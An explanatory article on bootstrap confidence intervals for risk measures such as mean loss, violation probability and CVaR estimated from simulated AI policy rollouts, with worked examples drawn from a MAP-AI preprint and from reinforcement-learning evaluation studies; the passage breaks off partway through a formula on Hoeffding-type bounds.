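# Bootstrap confidence intervals for risk estimates from simulated AI policy rollouts

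## Risk estimates from simulated rollouts

Before deploying an AI system, its developers can run it many times in a simulator and record how badly each run goes. They can then estimate the system's average loss, the chance that it breaks a rule, and the size of its worst failures. Another batch of runs would give somewhat different estimates, so each estimate needs an interval to show how much it could vary by chance. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws new data sets at random from the existing runs. It is easy to apply and often works, but a formula does just as well for some measures of risk, and the bootstrap fails badly for some kinds of loss.

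### Policies, scenarios and rollouts

The thing under evaluation is a policy, meaning the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. A scenario generator, which is part of the simulator, draws the circumstances that the policy will face: where the other cars are, how slippery the floor is, whether a component fails and when. A rollout is one complete simulated run of the policy in those circumstances, from the start to a fixed end. Each rollout then gets a loss, a single number that is larger the worse the run went. (Many authors score runs by utility, where larger is better. The loss is then just the utility with its sign reversed.)

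After N rollouts the evaluator has N losses, which are enough for most statistical purposes. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat a simulator as "an elaborate random number generator". On this view, a robot hand with twenty degrees of freedom and a pair of dice both produce independent draws from some distribution, and the statistics depend on the number of draws, not on the complexity of the system that produced them.

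This view assumes that the simulator reproduces the conditions of real use exactly, and that the rollouts are independent draws from one distribution, with no memory carried from one run to the next. Vincent and colleagues state both assumptions and add that neither will ever hold exactly in practice. Evaluators can largely ensure independence, but making the simulator accurate is harder, and running more rollouts does not correct its errors.

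### Four measures of risk

The mean loss is the average loss over all rollouts the simulator could produce, each weighted by its probability. The evaluator estimates it with the plain average of the N observed losses.

The violation probability is the chance that a rollout breaks a stated constraint, such as "no collision" or "total loss below 40". Its estimate is the fraction of simulated rollouts that break the constraint. This fraction is also a mean, with each rollout scored 1 if it breaks the constraint and 0 if it does not, and statisticians have much more precise methods for means of zeros and ones than for means in general.

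The other two measures describe the worst outcomes. Both use the tail share α, the fraction of outcomes counted as worst, which is always 0.05 here. (Vincent and colleagues count from the other end and would write 0.95.) VaR, or value at risk, is the loss that at most a share α of rollouts exceed. Formally, it is the smallest number v for which P(L ≤ v) ≥ 1 − α, where L is the loss of a random rollout. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes. With 1,000 rollouts, CVaR is the average of the 50 largest losses, and VaR is at the edge of that group. CVaR comes from finance, and *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) lists expected shortfall, conditional value at risk and average value at risk as names for it.

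Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, distinguish VaR, the *minimum* loss in the worst 5% of cases, from CVaR, the *expected* loss in those cases. They find it strange that financial risk managers most often asked about the minimum. VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond the threshold, so two policies can have the same VaR even if one loses slightly more than the threshold in its worst cases and the other loses everything.

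There is a trap in the definition of CVaR, and it matters for the example below. If losses vary continuously, one can average every loss at or above VaR and get the right answer. If many rollouts share the same loss, the group "at or above VaR" may hold more than 5% of outcomes, and the surplus drags the average down. Acerbi and Tasche therefore subtract the surplus. With v for VaR, their definition amounts to

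CVaR = [ E(L; L > v) + v × (α − P(L > v)) ] / α

where E(L; L > v) is the sum of all losses above v, each multiplied by its probability. The other term in the bracket takes just enough of the outcomes at v itself to fill up the worst 5%.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

*Policy Validation*, a 2022 textbook chapter, shows why a risk estimate should come with a measure of its uncertainty. In its example, 10,000 simulated aircraft encounters under a good collision-avoidance policy produce three collisions. The estimated collision probability is 0.0003, but one collision more or fewer would have changed it by a third. The standard formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.00004 to 0.00064. A probability can't be negative, so even this formula should be used with care when failures are rare.

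A confidence interval is a range that a procedure computes from the data. Under the definition that goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in the 1930s, a 95% procedure produces a range containing the true value in 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. Coverage is the share of evaluations in which the range actually contains the true value, and it can differ from the labeled level. If a procedure labeled 95% has 80% coverage, its intervals miss the true value four times as often as its users expect.

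Many people instead conclude from one particular 95% interval, say 0.06 to 0.09, that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between those two numbers. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this the fundamental confidence fallacy and give a deliberately silly counterexample. Their procedure estimates the mean of a continuous population from two observations. If the first is larger than the second, the reported interval is the whole number line; otherwise it is empty. This procedure contains the true mean exactly half the time, so it is a valid 50% procedure. But nobody who has seen the result would put the chance at 50%, because the whole line certainly contains the mean and the empty interval certainly does not. Neyman himself asked whether the stated percentage applies to an interval that has already been computed,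 and wrote that the answer "is obviously in the negative".

The misreading is common even among people with training. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misunderstandings in every group. A frequent one was treating a confidence interval as a range of probable values for the true quantity. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that computing an interval with that meaning requires a further assumption, a prior distribution describing how plausible each value was before the data came in. The same article adds that the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the interval are correct.

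Neyman offered a rule of conduct. Someone who always acts as if the true value lies inside the interval will be wrong 5% of the time over a long series of such decisions. The rule probably suits an institution that screens hundreds of policies better than one that wants to know about a single policy.

Coverage also has the practical advantage of being measurable in simulation. When the true value is available, one can repeat the whole evaluation many times with fresh rollouts and count how often the interval contains that value. Vincent and colleagues did something close to this for simulated robots that run, crawl and swim. They drew 1,000 fresh batches of 100 rollouts and computed from each batch an upper bound meant to hold at least 80% of the time. For all four measures, at least 80% of the bounds were above the true value.

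### The MAP-AI framework

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes that an AI system's policy should have to pass a test based on estimates like these before it is allowed to act. The framework is called MAP-AI, for Monte Carlo Alignment for Policy ("Monte Carlo" means estimation by repeated random simulation). The paper is a 24-page, single-author preprint posted on 5 January 2026, and should be given no more weight than such a preprint warrants. It is useful here because it sets out a complete evaluation, with intervals, in an environment simple enough to solve by hand.

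Under MAP-AI a policy is admissible only if

- its estimated violation probability is at most ε, and
- its estimated CVaR is at most κ.

Expected utility is used only afterwards, to choose among the policies that passed. The institution sets the limits ε and κ. Duffey regards them as decisions about how much risk to tolerate, not as facts, and gives no numbers for them, even in the worked example. The institution also chooses whether to compare the estimate itself or the cautious end of its confidence interval with the limit, but it must declare which. This choice can determine whether a policy passes when its estimate is close to a limit.

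In the preprint, Duffey makes the bootstrap the default and allows asymptotic intervals "where appropriate". Asymptotic intervals come from formulas that become exact as the number of rollouts grows. Duffey later says their use depends on "regularity conditions" but doesn't list any. For violation probabilities at modest N, Duffey also permits the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, two formulas made for proportions. Duffey gives no argument for the bootstrap over a formula, or the reverse, though this omission is not unusual.

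### The test environment and its true values

Duffey's test environment has two states, normal and adverse. A rollout lasts 20 steps. At each step, a system in the normal state has a 2% chance of switching to adverse, and it never switches back. Duffey compares an aggressive policy, A, with a cautious policy, B. Both policies are deterministic, so all the variation between rollouts comes from whether and when the system switches.

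In the normal state, A earns a utility of 1.2 per step and B earns 1.0. In the adverse state, both lose 2.0 per step. A also incurs a one-time penalty of 10 at the switch. A rollout violates the constraint if its total utility is −40 or lower, meaning a loss of 40 or more.

Everything therefore depends on one number, the count k of normal steps before the switch. The probability of exactly k normal steps followed by a switch is 0.98^k × 0.02, for k from 0 to 19. The probability of no switch at all is 0.98^20, or about 0.668. If the switch comes after k steps, the remaining 20 − k steps are adverse, and the losses are

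- for A: 2(20 − k) − 1.2k + 10 = 50 − 3.2k
- for B: 2(20 − k) − k = 40 − 3k

The worst outcomes are the ones with the earliest switches:

| Normal steps before the switch | Probability | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 50.0 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.0196 | 46.8 | 37 |
| 2 | 0.0192 | 43.6 | 34 |
| 3 | 0.0188 | 40.4 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.0184 | 37.2 | 28 |

A's violation probability is 1 − 0.98^4 = 0.0776, because A reaches a loss of 40 if the switch comes after three or fewer normal steps. B's is 0.02, because B reaches 40 only if there are no normal steps.

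Step j is normal with probability 0.98^j, so the expected number of normal steps is 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98^20 = 16.29, and the expected number of adverse steps is 3.71. B's mean utility is 16.29 × 1.0 − 3.71 × 2.0 = 8.86. A's mean utility is 16.29 × 1.2 − 3.71 × 2.0 − 10 × 0.332 = 8.80, where 0.332 is the probability of a switch.

CVaR takes one more step because the losses come in lumps. For A, the outcomes with losses of 50 and 46.8 have a combined probability of 0.0396. The worst 5% needs another 0.0104, and this must come from the outcome with a loss of 43.6, which is therefore A's VaR. So

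CVaR of A = (0.02 × 50 + 0.0196 × 46.8 + 0.0104 × 43.6) / 0.05 = 47.41

The same calculation for B, whose VaR is 34, gives (0.02 × 40 + 0.0196 × 37 + 0.0104 × 34) / 0.05 = 37.58.

Duffey estimated these quantities from 200,000 rollouts per policy:

| | A, true | A, Duffey's estimate | B, true | B, Duffey's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 8.80 | 8.753 | 8.86 | 8.874 |
| Violation probability | 0.0776 | 0.07818 | 0.0200 | 0.02035 |
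| CVaR (α = 0.05) | 47.41 | 47.443 | 37.58 | 37.604 |

The agreement is good, and it resolves an ambiguity in the preprint. Duffey writes that the system begins in the normal state, which could mean that the first step is always normal. In that case B's loss could never exceed 37, B would never violate the constraint, and A's violation probability would be 0.0588. The published estimates fit only the reading used above, in which the switch can happen before the first step.

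The preprint's printed formula for CVaR averages every loss at or above the estimated VaR, which Acerbi and Tasche warn against. In this environment, it would give about 46.84 for A and 37.04 for B. Duffey's figures are far from those and close to the exact values, so the code presumably did not follow the printed formula and correctly averaged the worst 10,000 of the 200,000 rollouts.

Duffey declares A inadmissible and B admissible. Readers can't check this result without values for ε and κ, though many limits would produce it, such as any ε between 0.021 and 0.078. The example is also a little weaker than presented. It is meant to show a danger that expected utility hides, but B also has the higher expected utility, though by just 0.07, so a developer who compared only the true means would still have picked the safer policy.

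In this environment, sampling error can determine whether a policy is accepted. If an institution set ε at 0.02, B's true violation probability of 0.02 would meet the limit, but Duffey's estimate of 0.02035 would exclude B. A new evaluation would exclude it about half the time, however many rollouts it used. A small evaluation can also underestimate the risk. With 100 rollouts, there is a 13% chance (0.98^100) that B never violates the constraint, which would make the estimated violation probability zero.

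## How the bootstrap produces an interval

The bootstrap uses only the existing rollouts to approximate how much an estimate would vary by chance if an evaluator repeated the whole evaluation a few thousand times with fresh rollouts. Few evaluators have the resources to run that many repeats, and those who do would be better off pooling all the rollouts into one more precise estimate.

### Resampling the rollouts

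Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, describes it as "treating the data as if they were the population". Nobody knows the true distribution of the losses, so the bootstrap uses the N observed losses instead, each with probability 1/N. A computer can draw any number of new data sets from these losses. The variation of the estimate across those data sets is used to approximate its variation across real evaluations.

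The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the estimate from the N observed losses.
2. Draw N losses at random from the observed ones, putting each back before the next draw. The result is a resample.
3. Compute the same estimate from the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are R resampled estimates, where R is often 10,000.
5. Take the standard deviation of the R estimates as the bootstrap standard error, and build an interval from their distribution.

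Step 2 assumes independent rollouts. If several rollouts share a scenario, the computer has to draw the whole group together.

The bootstrap puts each loss back after drawing it, because otherwise every resample would be the original data in a different order. A given rollout appears once per resample on average, but it may appear several times or not at all. In a large data set, each resample leaves out about 37% of the rollouts.

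The number of times an observation appears in a resample is close to a Poisson variable with mean 1, which helps when the data are too big for one machine. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes how Google uses this for search records stored on tens of thousands of machines. For each resample, each user gets a random Poisson count as a weight, and the machines add up their weighted totals without assembling the complete resample. The same method would work for rollouts.

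The resampled estimates center on the observed estimate, not the true value, so averaging them does not improve the estimate. They are useful only for judging its accuracy.

### A worked example with ten losses

Suppose ten rollouts produce losses of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 20. Their mean is 4. The squared distances from the mean add up to 324, and the loss of 20 accounts for 256 of that.

For a mean, we can calculate the bootstrap standard error without resampling. The stand-in distribution puts probability 1/10 on each loss, so its variance is 324/10 = 32.4. The mean of ten independent draws from it has variance 32.4/10 = 3.24, so the standard error is exactly 1.8.

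The textbook formula divides 324 by 9, which gives a variance of 36 and a slightly larger standard error of √(36/10) = 1.90. It divides by N − 1 because the sample mean is the point that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the data, so that sum is a little smaller than it would be around the true mean. The bootstrap divides by N and doesn't correct for this, so its standard error for a mean is too small by a factor of √((N − 1)/N), which is 0.949 for ten rollouts and 0.9995 for a thousand.

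The bootstrap makes the standard error too small by a factor that depends on the size of each group resampled separately. Hesterberg gives the example of a British Department of Work and Pensions welfare survey with two people in each stratum. An ordinary bootstrap within strata would have multiplied the standard error by √(1/2), making it about 29% too small, however many strata there were. One remedy is to draw N − 1 observations instead of N from each group of size N.

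The loss of 20 has a large effect on the resamples. The chance that all ten draws miss it is 0.9^10, or 35%. At the other extreme, some resamples contain it three times or more:

| Copies of the loss of 20 | Share of resamples | Average resample mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 38.7% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 5.8 |
| 3 or more | 7.0% | 7.9 |

With so few losses, one can count all 10^10 equally likely sequences of draws and get the exact bootstrap distribution. Its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, 1.3 and 8.0, are the limits of the 95% interval. Nearly every resample with a mean above 8.0 contains the loss of 20 at least three times, so the upper limit depends almost entirely on one rollout. This dependence is a much bigger problem when the losses have infinite variance.

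### Four kinds of bootstrap interval

Several methods can turn the resampled estimates into a 95% interval. Below, T is the estimate from the original rollouts, T* is the estimate from a resample, and q(2.5) and q(97.5) are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the T* values.

**The percentile interval** runs from q(2.5) to q(97.5), which is 1.3 to 8.0 in the example. Both ends are values that the estimate took in some resample, so an interval for a violation probability can't go below zero, unlike the formula's interval in the collision-avoidance example. The interval also gives equivalent answers on any scale. For example, taking logarithms of its ends gives the interval for the logarithm of the quantity.

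The percentile interval handles bias badly. If an estimator tends to be too high by some amount, T tends to be too high by that amount and the T* values tend to be higher than T by about the same amount, so the interval is shifted up by about twice the bias.

**The basic interval** uses the differences T* − T to approximate the error of T. It runs from 2T − q(97.5) to 2T − q(2.5), which is the percentile interval reflected around T. The reflection removes a simple bias. In the example, the interval is 0.0 to 6.7.

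The reflection is harmful when losses are skewed. The percentile interval in the example extends 2.7 below the mean and 4.0 above it, while the basic interval extends 4.0 below and 2.7 above. The interval should extend further above the mean, even though one freak loss may have inflated it, because an evaluation that happens to miss the rare large losses underestimates both the mean and the spread. Its standard error is then too small, so its interval must extend many standard errors upward to reach the true value. Hesterberg finds that even the percentile interval makes only about a third of the skewness correction needed, and he advises against using the basic interval in practice.

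**The BCa interval** (bias-corrected and accelerated), which Efron published in 1987, keeps the percentile idea but chooses different percentiles. In place of the 2.5th and 97.5th it uses the levels

p = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − c(z₀ + z)) )

with z = −1.96 for the lower end and z = 1.96 for the upper. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The bias correction z₀ is the normal value that corresponds to the share of resampled estimates below T, so it is zero if exactly half are below. The acceleration c allows for a standard error that changes with the true value. To compute it, leave out each rollout i in turn, recalculate the estimate, and let dᵢ be the average of these N estimates minus the one without rollout i. Then

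c = Σdᵢ³ / (6 (Σdᵢ²)^1.5)

If z₀ and c are both zero, the formula returns the ordinary percentile interval. In the example, about 54% of resample means are below 4, so z₀ = 0.09. For a mean, dᵢ is proportional to the difference between loss i and the mean, so c = 3924 / (6 × 324^1.5) = 0.112. The adjusted levels are roughly the 7th and 99.7th percentiles, which moves both ends of the interval toward the large losses, to about 1.7 and 10.

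**The studentized interval**, also known as the bootstrap t, divides each resampled error by that resample's own standard error:

t* = (T* − T) / SE*

The interval then runs from T − t*(97.5) × SE to T − t*(2.5) × SE, where SE is the standard error from the original data. The upper percentile of t* therefore sets the lower end of the interval. A textbook t interval has the same form but takes its multipliers from a table that assumes normal data, whereas the bootstrap estimates them from the data at hand.

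The difference can be large. Suppose a resample of the ten losses contains an extra 2 instead of the 20: 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7. Its mean is 2.2 and its standard error is 0.66, so t* is −2.7, which would be very rare under a normal curve. About 11% of resamples omit both the 7 and the 20, and most of those have a t* well below −4. The upper end of the studentized interval is therefore well above 10. The interval is awkwardly wide, but ten rollouts with a single loss as large as 20 contain little information about the mean.

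The studentized interval also needs a standard error for every resample. A formula gives the standard error of a mean, but for an estimate without such a formula, the computer has to bootstrap each resample. With 10,000 resamples and 100 second-level resamples of each, that takes just over a million calculations of the estimate.

### Coverage error

The direction in which an interval misses matters for an approval rule. An interval entirely below the true loss makes a policy look safer than it is, and one entirely above makes it look more dangerous. A good 95% interval should miss 2.5% of the time on each side.

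The percentile and basic intervals have a one-sided coverage error of order N^(−1/2), the same as the textbook formula. The BCa and studentized intervals have an error of order N^(−1). Quadrupling the number of rollouts halves the first error and cuts the second by three quarters.

Lam (2022) notes in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* that the two-sided error of the percentile and basic intervals is of order N^(−1). The error on each side can be larger, because too many misses on one side offset too few on the other. For example, consider the mean of 100 draws from an exponential distribution, which is moderately skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. Hesterberg's approximation implies that a textbook t interval lies too low 4.2% of the time and too high 0.8% of the time, compared with about 3.6% and 1.4% for the percentile interval. Both intervals miss 5% of the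 time in total, but they more often lie too low, which understates risk.

According to Horowitz, the faster N^(−1) rate requires independent rollouts, an estimate that is a smooth function of averages, and an underlying distribution with enough finite moments. The averages must also satisfy the Cramér condition, a technical requirement that holds for continuous data and fails for discrete data. Several quantities in an AI evaluation do not meet these conditions. A violation is either 0 or 1, the loss in Duffey's environment has only 21 possible values, and VaR is a quantile, which is not a smooth function of averages. The bootstrap may still work for these quantities, but this theory does not establish the faster rate for them.

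Hesterberg also measured coverage by simulation, using 10,000 data sets at most sample sizes and 10,000 resamples from each. He looked for the number of draws from an exponential distribution at which an interval for the mean misses between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side:

| Interval | One-sided error | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook t | N^(−1/2) | 4,815 |
| Percentile | N^(−1/2) | 2,383 |
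| Basic | N^(−1/2) | more than 8,000 |
| BCa | N^(−1) | not in the comparison |
| Studentized | N^(−1) | 101 |

Real data can be worse, as with the 1,664 telephone repair times that Hesterberg analyzed, which had a long upper tail. By his estimate, a t interval for their mean would be too low 3.5% of the time instead of 2.5%, and a percentile interval would be too low about 3.2% of the time. The t interval's rate is 39% above the intended 2.5%. Reducing that excess to 10% would take about 16 times as many repairs, because the error shrinks only with the square root of N.

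In small samples, the percentile interval has two further weaknesses that the order of the error does not capture. Its width reflects a standard error that is too small, and unlike the t interval, it does not allow for uncertainty in that standard error. Hesterberg calculates that even for normal data, which have no skewness, these weaknesses together raise the miss rate on each side to 4.8% with ten observations and 7.7% with five, so coverage is about 90% and 85%. For exponential data, the ordinary t interval is more accurate than the percentile interval for samples of up to 34 observations.

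Hesterberg calls the common habit of using the bootstrap for small samples and formulas for large ones "backward", at least for percentile intervals and means. His expanded percentile interval corrects much of the small-sample error by moving the percentiles outward, but it does not correct for skewness. With ten observations, it uses the 0.86th and 99.14th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th.

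### Too few resamples and too few rollouts

Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2025) separate two sources of error in a bootstrap: the computer draws a finite number of resamples, and the observed data differ from the true distribution. Drawing more resamples reduces the first error but not the second.

The size of the first error is easy to calculate. The computed 97.5th percentile should leave 2.5% of the full bootstrap distribution above it. With R resamples, the share it actually leaves above has a standard deviation of about

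√(0.025 × 0.975 / R) = 0.156 / √R

The share of the bootstrap distribution below the lower endpoint of a 95% interval should be 2.5%, but it varies with the random resamples. With 1,000 resamples its standard error is half a percentage point, so the share is usually between 1.5% and 3.5%. With 10,000 it is usually between 2.2% and 2.8%. Hesterberg asks for a 95% chance that the share is between 2.25% and 2.75%, which requires 14,982 resamples. He recommends 10,000 for routine use and more when a decision is close.

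If the resampled estimates are roughly normal, the noise in each end of the interval, in units of loss, has a standard deviation of about 2.7 bootstrap standard errors divided by √R. In the ten-loss example the distribution is skewed, and the standard deviation for the upper end of 8.0 is somewhat larger than this, at about 0.18 with 1,000 resamples and 0.06 with 10,000. An institution that compares the upper end with a fixed limit should therefore record the random seed or use enough resamples that the seed does not matter.

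Older advice called for fewer resamples. In 1993 Efron suggested 200 for a standard error and 1,000 for an interval. Hesterberg objects that this advice dates from when computing was expensive and was based on comparing the resampling noise with the much larger variation between data sets. His main concern, rather than coverage, is that two people who analyze the same data should get the same answer. Moderately noisy endpoints make some intervals too long and others too short, so coverage is about right on average. He compares this to tossing a coin to decide between a 94% and a 96% interval.

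The second error is usually much larger. Suppose the rollout that lost 20 had lost 2 instead. The estimated mean would have been 2.2 instead of 4, the bootstrap standard error 0.63 instead of 1.8, and the upper end of the percentile interval below 4 instead of at 8. Both data sets could easily come from the same policy, but resampling the second one more times would never produce a loss of 20, because it doesn't contain one.

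The same thing can happen with a violation probability. If 100 rollouts of Duffey's policy B contain no violation, no resample contains one either, and the percentile interval is zero to zero, whatever the value of R. Only more rollouts or a method that uses information from outside the sample can help.

### The cheap bootstrap

Ten thousand resamples take almost no compute when the estimate is an average of stored losses, but far more when each resample requires training a model or running a new batch of simulations. Lam's cheap bootstrap is for the latter case and works, in principle, with a single resample.

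Its interval is

T ± t(R) × S, where S² = (1/R) × Σ(T* − T)²

and t(R) is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with R degrees of freedom. S measures the typical distance of a resampled estimate from the original one. For large R the multiplier approaches 1.96 and S approaches the bootstrap standard error, so the result is the ordinary normal interval. For R = 1 the multiplier is 12.7.

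The method relies on large samples, in which the error of the original estimate, T minus the true value, is approximately normal with some unknown standard deviation. The difference T* − T is approximately normal with the same standard deviation, whatever the original data were, so it is approximately independent of that error. Dividing the error by this difference cancels the unknown standard deviation, and the ratio follows a t distribution, as in a textbook t interval based on very few observations. Lam uses the resamples only to estimate the width of the distribution, whereas an ordinary bootstrap uses them to estimate the whole distribution.

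Lam tested this on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 100 draws from an exponential distribution. The target was the distribution's 60th percentile, which is a VaR with a tail share of 0.4.

| Resamples | Cheap bootstrap: coverage | Cheap bootstrap: mean width | Percentile interval: coverage | Percentile interval: mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 2.42 | impossible | – |
| 2 | 93% | 0.95 | 32% | 0.14 |
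| 5 | 92% | 0.63 | 69% | 0.29 |
| 10 | 92% | 0.53 | 80% | 0.37 |
| 50 | 94% | 0.50 | 92% | 0.44 |

The percentile interval needs enough resamples to locate its percentiles, and with ten or fewer it contains the true value far too rarely. The basic interval's coverage was only 86% even with 50 resamples. The cheap bootstrap has nearly the right coverage even with one resample, but its intervals are wide when there are few resamples. In Lam's large-sample calculation, their average width is about five times the ideal with one resample, 25% above it with five, and 11% above it with ten.

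A single resample also makes the interval's width erratic. In the ten-loss example, a resample with a mean of 2.2 would give an interval of 4 ± 22.9. About one resample in forty has a mean of exactly 4, which would shrink the interval to a single point. Five or ten resamples are a more sensible minimum when the budget allows.

The cheap bootstrap compensates only for having few resamples. Its one-sided coverage error is still of order N^(−1/2), and its guarantee holds only if the estimate is approximately normal and the resamples reproduce its variation. A sample of ten rollouts with one extreme loss is far from meeting these conditions.

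## The case for the bootstrap as the default

Duffey makes the bootstrap the default without arguing for it. The reasons are easy to reconstruct from the way other researchers use the method:

- One procedure gives an interval for the mean, the violation probability, CVaR and any score built from them.
- The evaluator doesn't have to assume a distribution for the losses.
- The interval can extend further on one side than on the other, and it stays within the range of possible values.
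- Resampling costs far less than running new rollouts.

All four are partly right, but none of them holds equally well for every measure and every simulator.

### From Atari games to safety tests

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. Training is random, so the same algorithm can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in the next, and a fair comparison requires several runs of each algorithm. Under the standard protocol in 2021, five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games took over 1,000 days of GPU time, so researchers usually did only three to ten runs per game. Most published comparisons did not account for the resulting uncertainty.

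Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended a stratified bootstrap in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. With N training runs on each of M games, the computer draws N runs with replacement separately within each game, computes the overall score across all M games, and repeats this 50,000 times. The percentiles of those overall scores give the interval. Ten runs on each of 26 games provide 260 scores, a much better basis for resampling than the ten scores from any single game.

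To test the method, researchers trained an algorithm called DER 200 times on each of 26 Atari games and treated the score over all 200 runs as the true value. They then drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs, computed an interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained that value. Percentile intervals had good coverage from about ten runs per game, but with three runs per game they were too narrow. The BCa interval did worse than the percentile interval at these sample sizes despite its better theoretical error rate, perhaps because it must estimate its corrections from the same few runs. An interval for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 were too few.

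Intervals from three runs per game are predictably too narrow, because resampling within small groups underestimates the standard error, as in the welfare survey. The estimated standard error is only 0.82 times the correct value, so an interval meant to extend 1.96 standard errors on each side extends only 1.60. Its coverage for a mean over many games is about 89%. With ten runs per game, coverage is about 94%.

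The test slightly overstates the method's coverage because the small sets came from the same 200 runs that defined the true value. By the usual formula for sampling without replacement, a method with 95% true coverage would appear to have 95.6% coverage for sets of ten runs and 97.6% for sets of 50.

A more serious limitation for risk estimates is that Agarwal and colleagues tested coverage only for the mean, the median and the interquartile mean. The interquartile mean, which they recommend, discards the best and worst quarters of the runs, so it leaves out the outcomes a safety evaluation most needs to measure. They also suggest reporting the average score of the worst 25% of runs, which is a CVaR with a tail share of 0.25. They give bootstrap intervals for this average but don't test their coverage.

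Researchers still use the bootstrap five years after the Atari results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, cites the Atari results when it describes bootstrap intervals as "often more robust" than intervals based on the normal distribution. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) uses 100,000 resamples, with 350 training runs per condition in its experiments without neural networks. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the bootstrap in safety tests, giving intervals for chemical and biological risk from 1,000 resamples. Each resample draws questions first and then repeated answers to each question.

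### Intervals for alignment scores

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, used both bootstrap intervals and formulas in one evaluation. They trained language models with up to 3 billion parameters on text that included first-person comments reflecting a written set of values, which they call a constitution. They tested whether these models behaved better than models trained without the comments.

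| Metric | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on 678 multiple-choice questions about the constitution | Percentile bootstrap over questions |
| Share of moral dilemmas in which the model makes a risky choice | Percentile bootstrap over dilemmas |
| Success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers, averaged over eight test sets | Bootstrap over prompts, separately within each set |
| Refusals of harmless requests, averaged over two test sets | Bootstrap over prompts, separately within each set |
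| General capability tests | Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors |
| Constitution accuracy after further training on other text | Wilson interval |

Minder and colleagues seem to have chosen each method for convenience. They ran the capability tests with standard software that already reports standard errors. One capability score had no standard error because it pools a varying number of instructions per prompt, so they bootstrapped it. They used Wilson intervals where results for individual questions were unavailable.

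The choice between the bootstrap and a formula hardly matters for the constitution questions. One model answered 66.7% of the 678 questions correctly. The standard error is √(0.667 × 0.333 / 678), or 1.8 percentage points, so the formula gives an interval of roughly 63% to 70%. A percentile bootstrap interval from enough resamples would be almost identical.

Most of their bootstrap intervals used 2,000 resamples. For the comparison of smaller and larger models, they raised this to 10,000 because the intervals changed with the random seed. By the earlier approximation, the random error in each end of the interval for the accuracy above is 0.11 percentage points with 2,000 resamples and 0.05 with 10,000. An error of 0.11 points can change the last printed digit, but it affects a conclusion only if the end of the interval is very close to zero or some limit.

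Minder and colleagues note that their intervals don't account for errors by the automated judge, differences between training runs, or randomness in the model's sampled answers.

### One procedure for every measure

The generality of the bootstrap is most useful for scores whose confidence intervals have no convenient formula. One example is F1, a common score for classifiers, which is the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of true cases that the classifier finds and the share of its positive classifications that are correct. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) points out that the standard intervals for a proportion do not apply to F1, because F1 is not itself a proportion.

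Confidence intervals are even harder to derive for ratings of game-playing agents, because each agent's rating depends on the results of all the others. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates language-model agents on the Elo scale, the system used in chess. It resamples the game results 500 times and refits the whole rating model each time. This produces intervals that extend further on one side than the other, without anyone having to derive a formula.

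But the software also produces an interval when the method doesn't work, as when estimating the largest possible loss. About 63% of resamples contain the largest observed loss, and none contain anything larger, so the upper end of the percentile interval is the largest observed loss. The true worst case is almost always worse. Hesterberg writes that the bootstrap "fails altogether" for the distribution of a maximum.

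The estimated CVaR can be close to a maximum or a mean, depending on the number of rollouts. With 20 rollouts and a tail share of 0.05, it is the largest loss. With 100 rollouts it is the average of the five largest losses, and with 10,000 it is the average of the 500 largest. The same bootstrap code returns an interval in all three cases, without warning that the interval from 20 rollouts is worthless.

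Complicated scores can also fail to compute in individual resamples. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* discards any resample in which the rating model does not converge. This is harmless if it happens rarely, but if the discarded resamples tend to be the extreme ones, the intervals computed from the rest are too narrow.

### No assumed distribution

Neither the bootstrap nor the textbook interval for a mean requires normally distributed losses. The textbook interval requires only that the *average* of many losses be approximately normal, which the central limit theorem ensures for independent losses with finite variance. For a violation probability, the evaluator does not have to guess a distribution, because the number of violations in independent rollouts follows a binomial distribution exactly.

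The bootstrap still needs independent rollouts, or at least independent clusters of related rollouts. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests language models against simulated scams, resamples 20 such clusters, each a family of scenarios. The bootstrap also needs enough rollouts for the observed losses to resemble the true distribution, and that can take a great many when severe losses are rare.

Some confidence intervals are valid for any distribution within a known range. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021) derive such bounds for the variance of a policy's results. These bounds assume independent runs but no particular sample size. They also derive bootstrap intervals, which they describe as "approximate but often more practical".

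The guarantee makes the interval wider. For a mean, the simplest bound of this type is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a 95% interval of

estimate ± (largest possible loss − smallest possible loss) × √(ln 40 / 2N)

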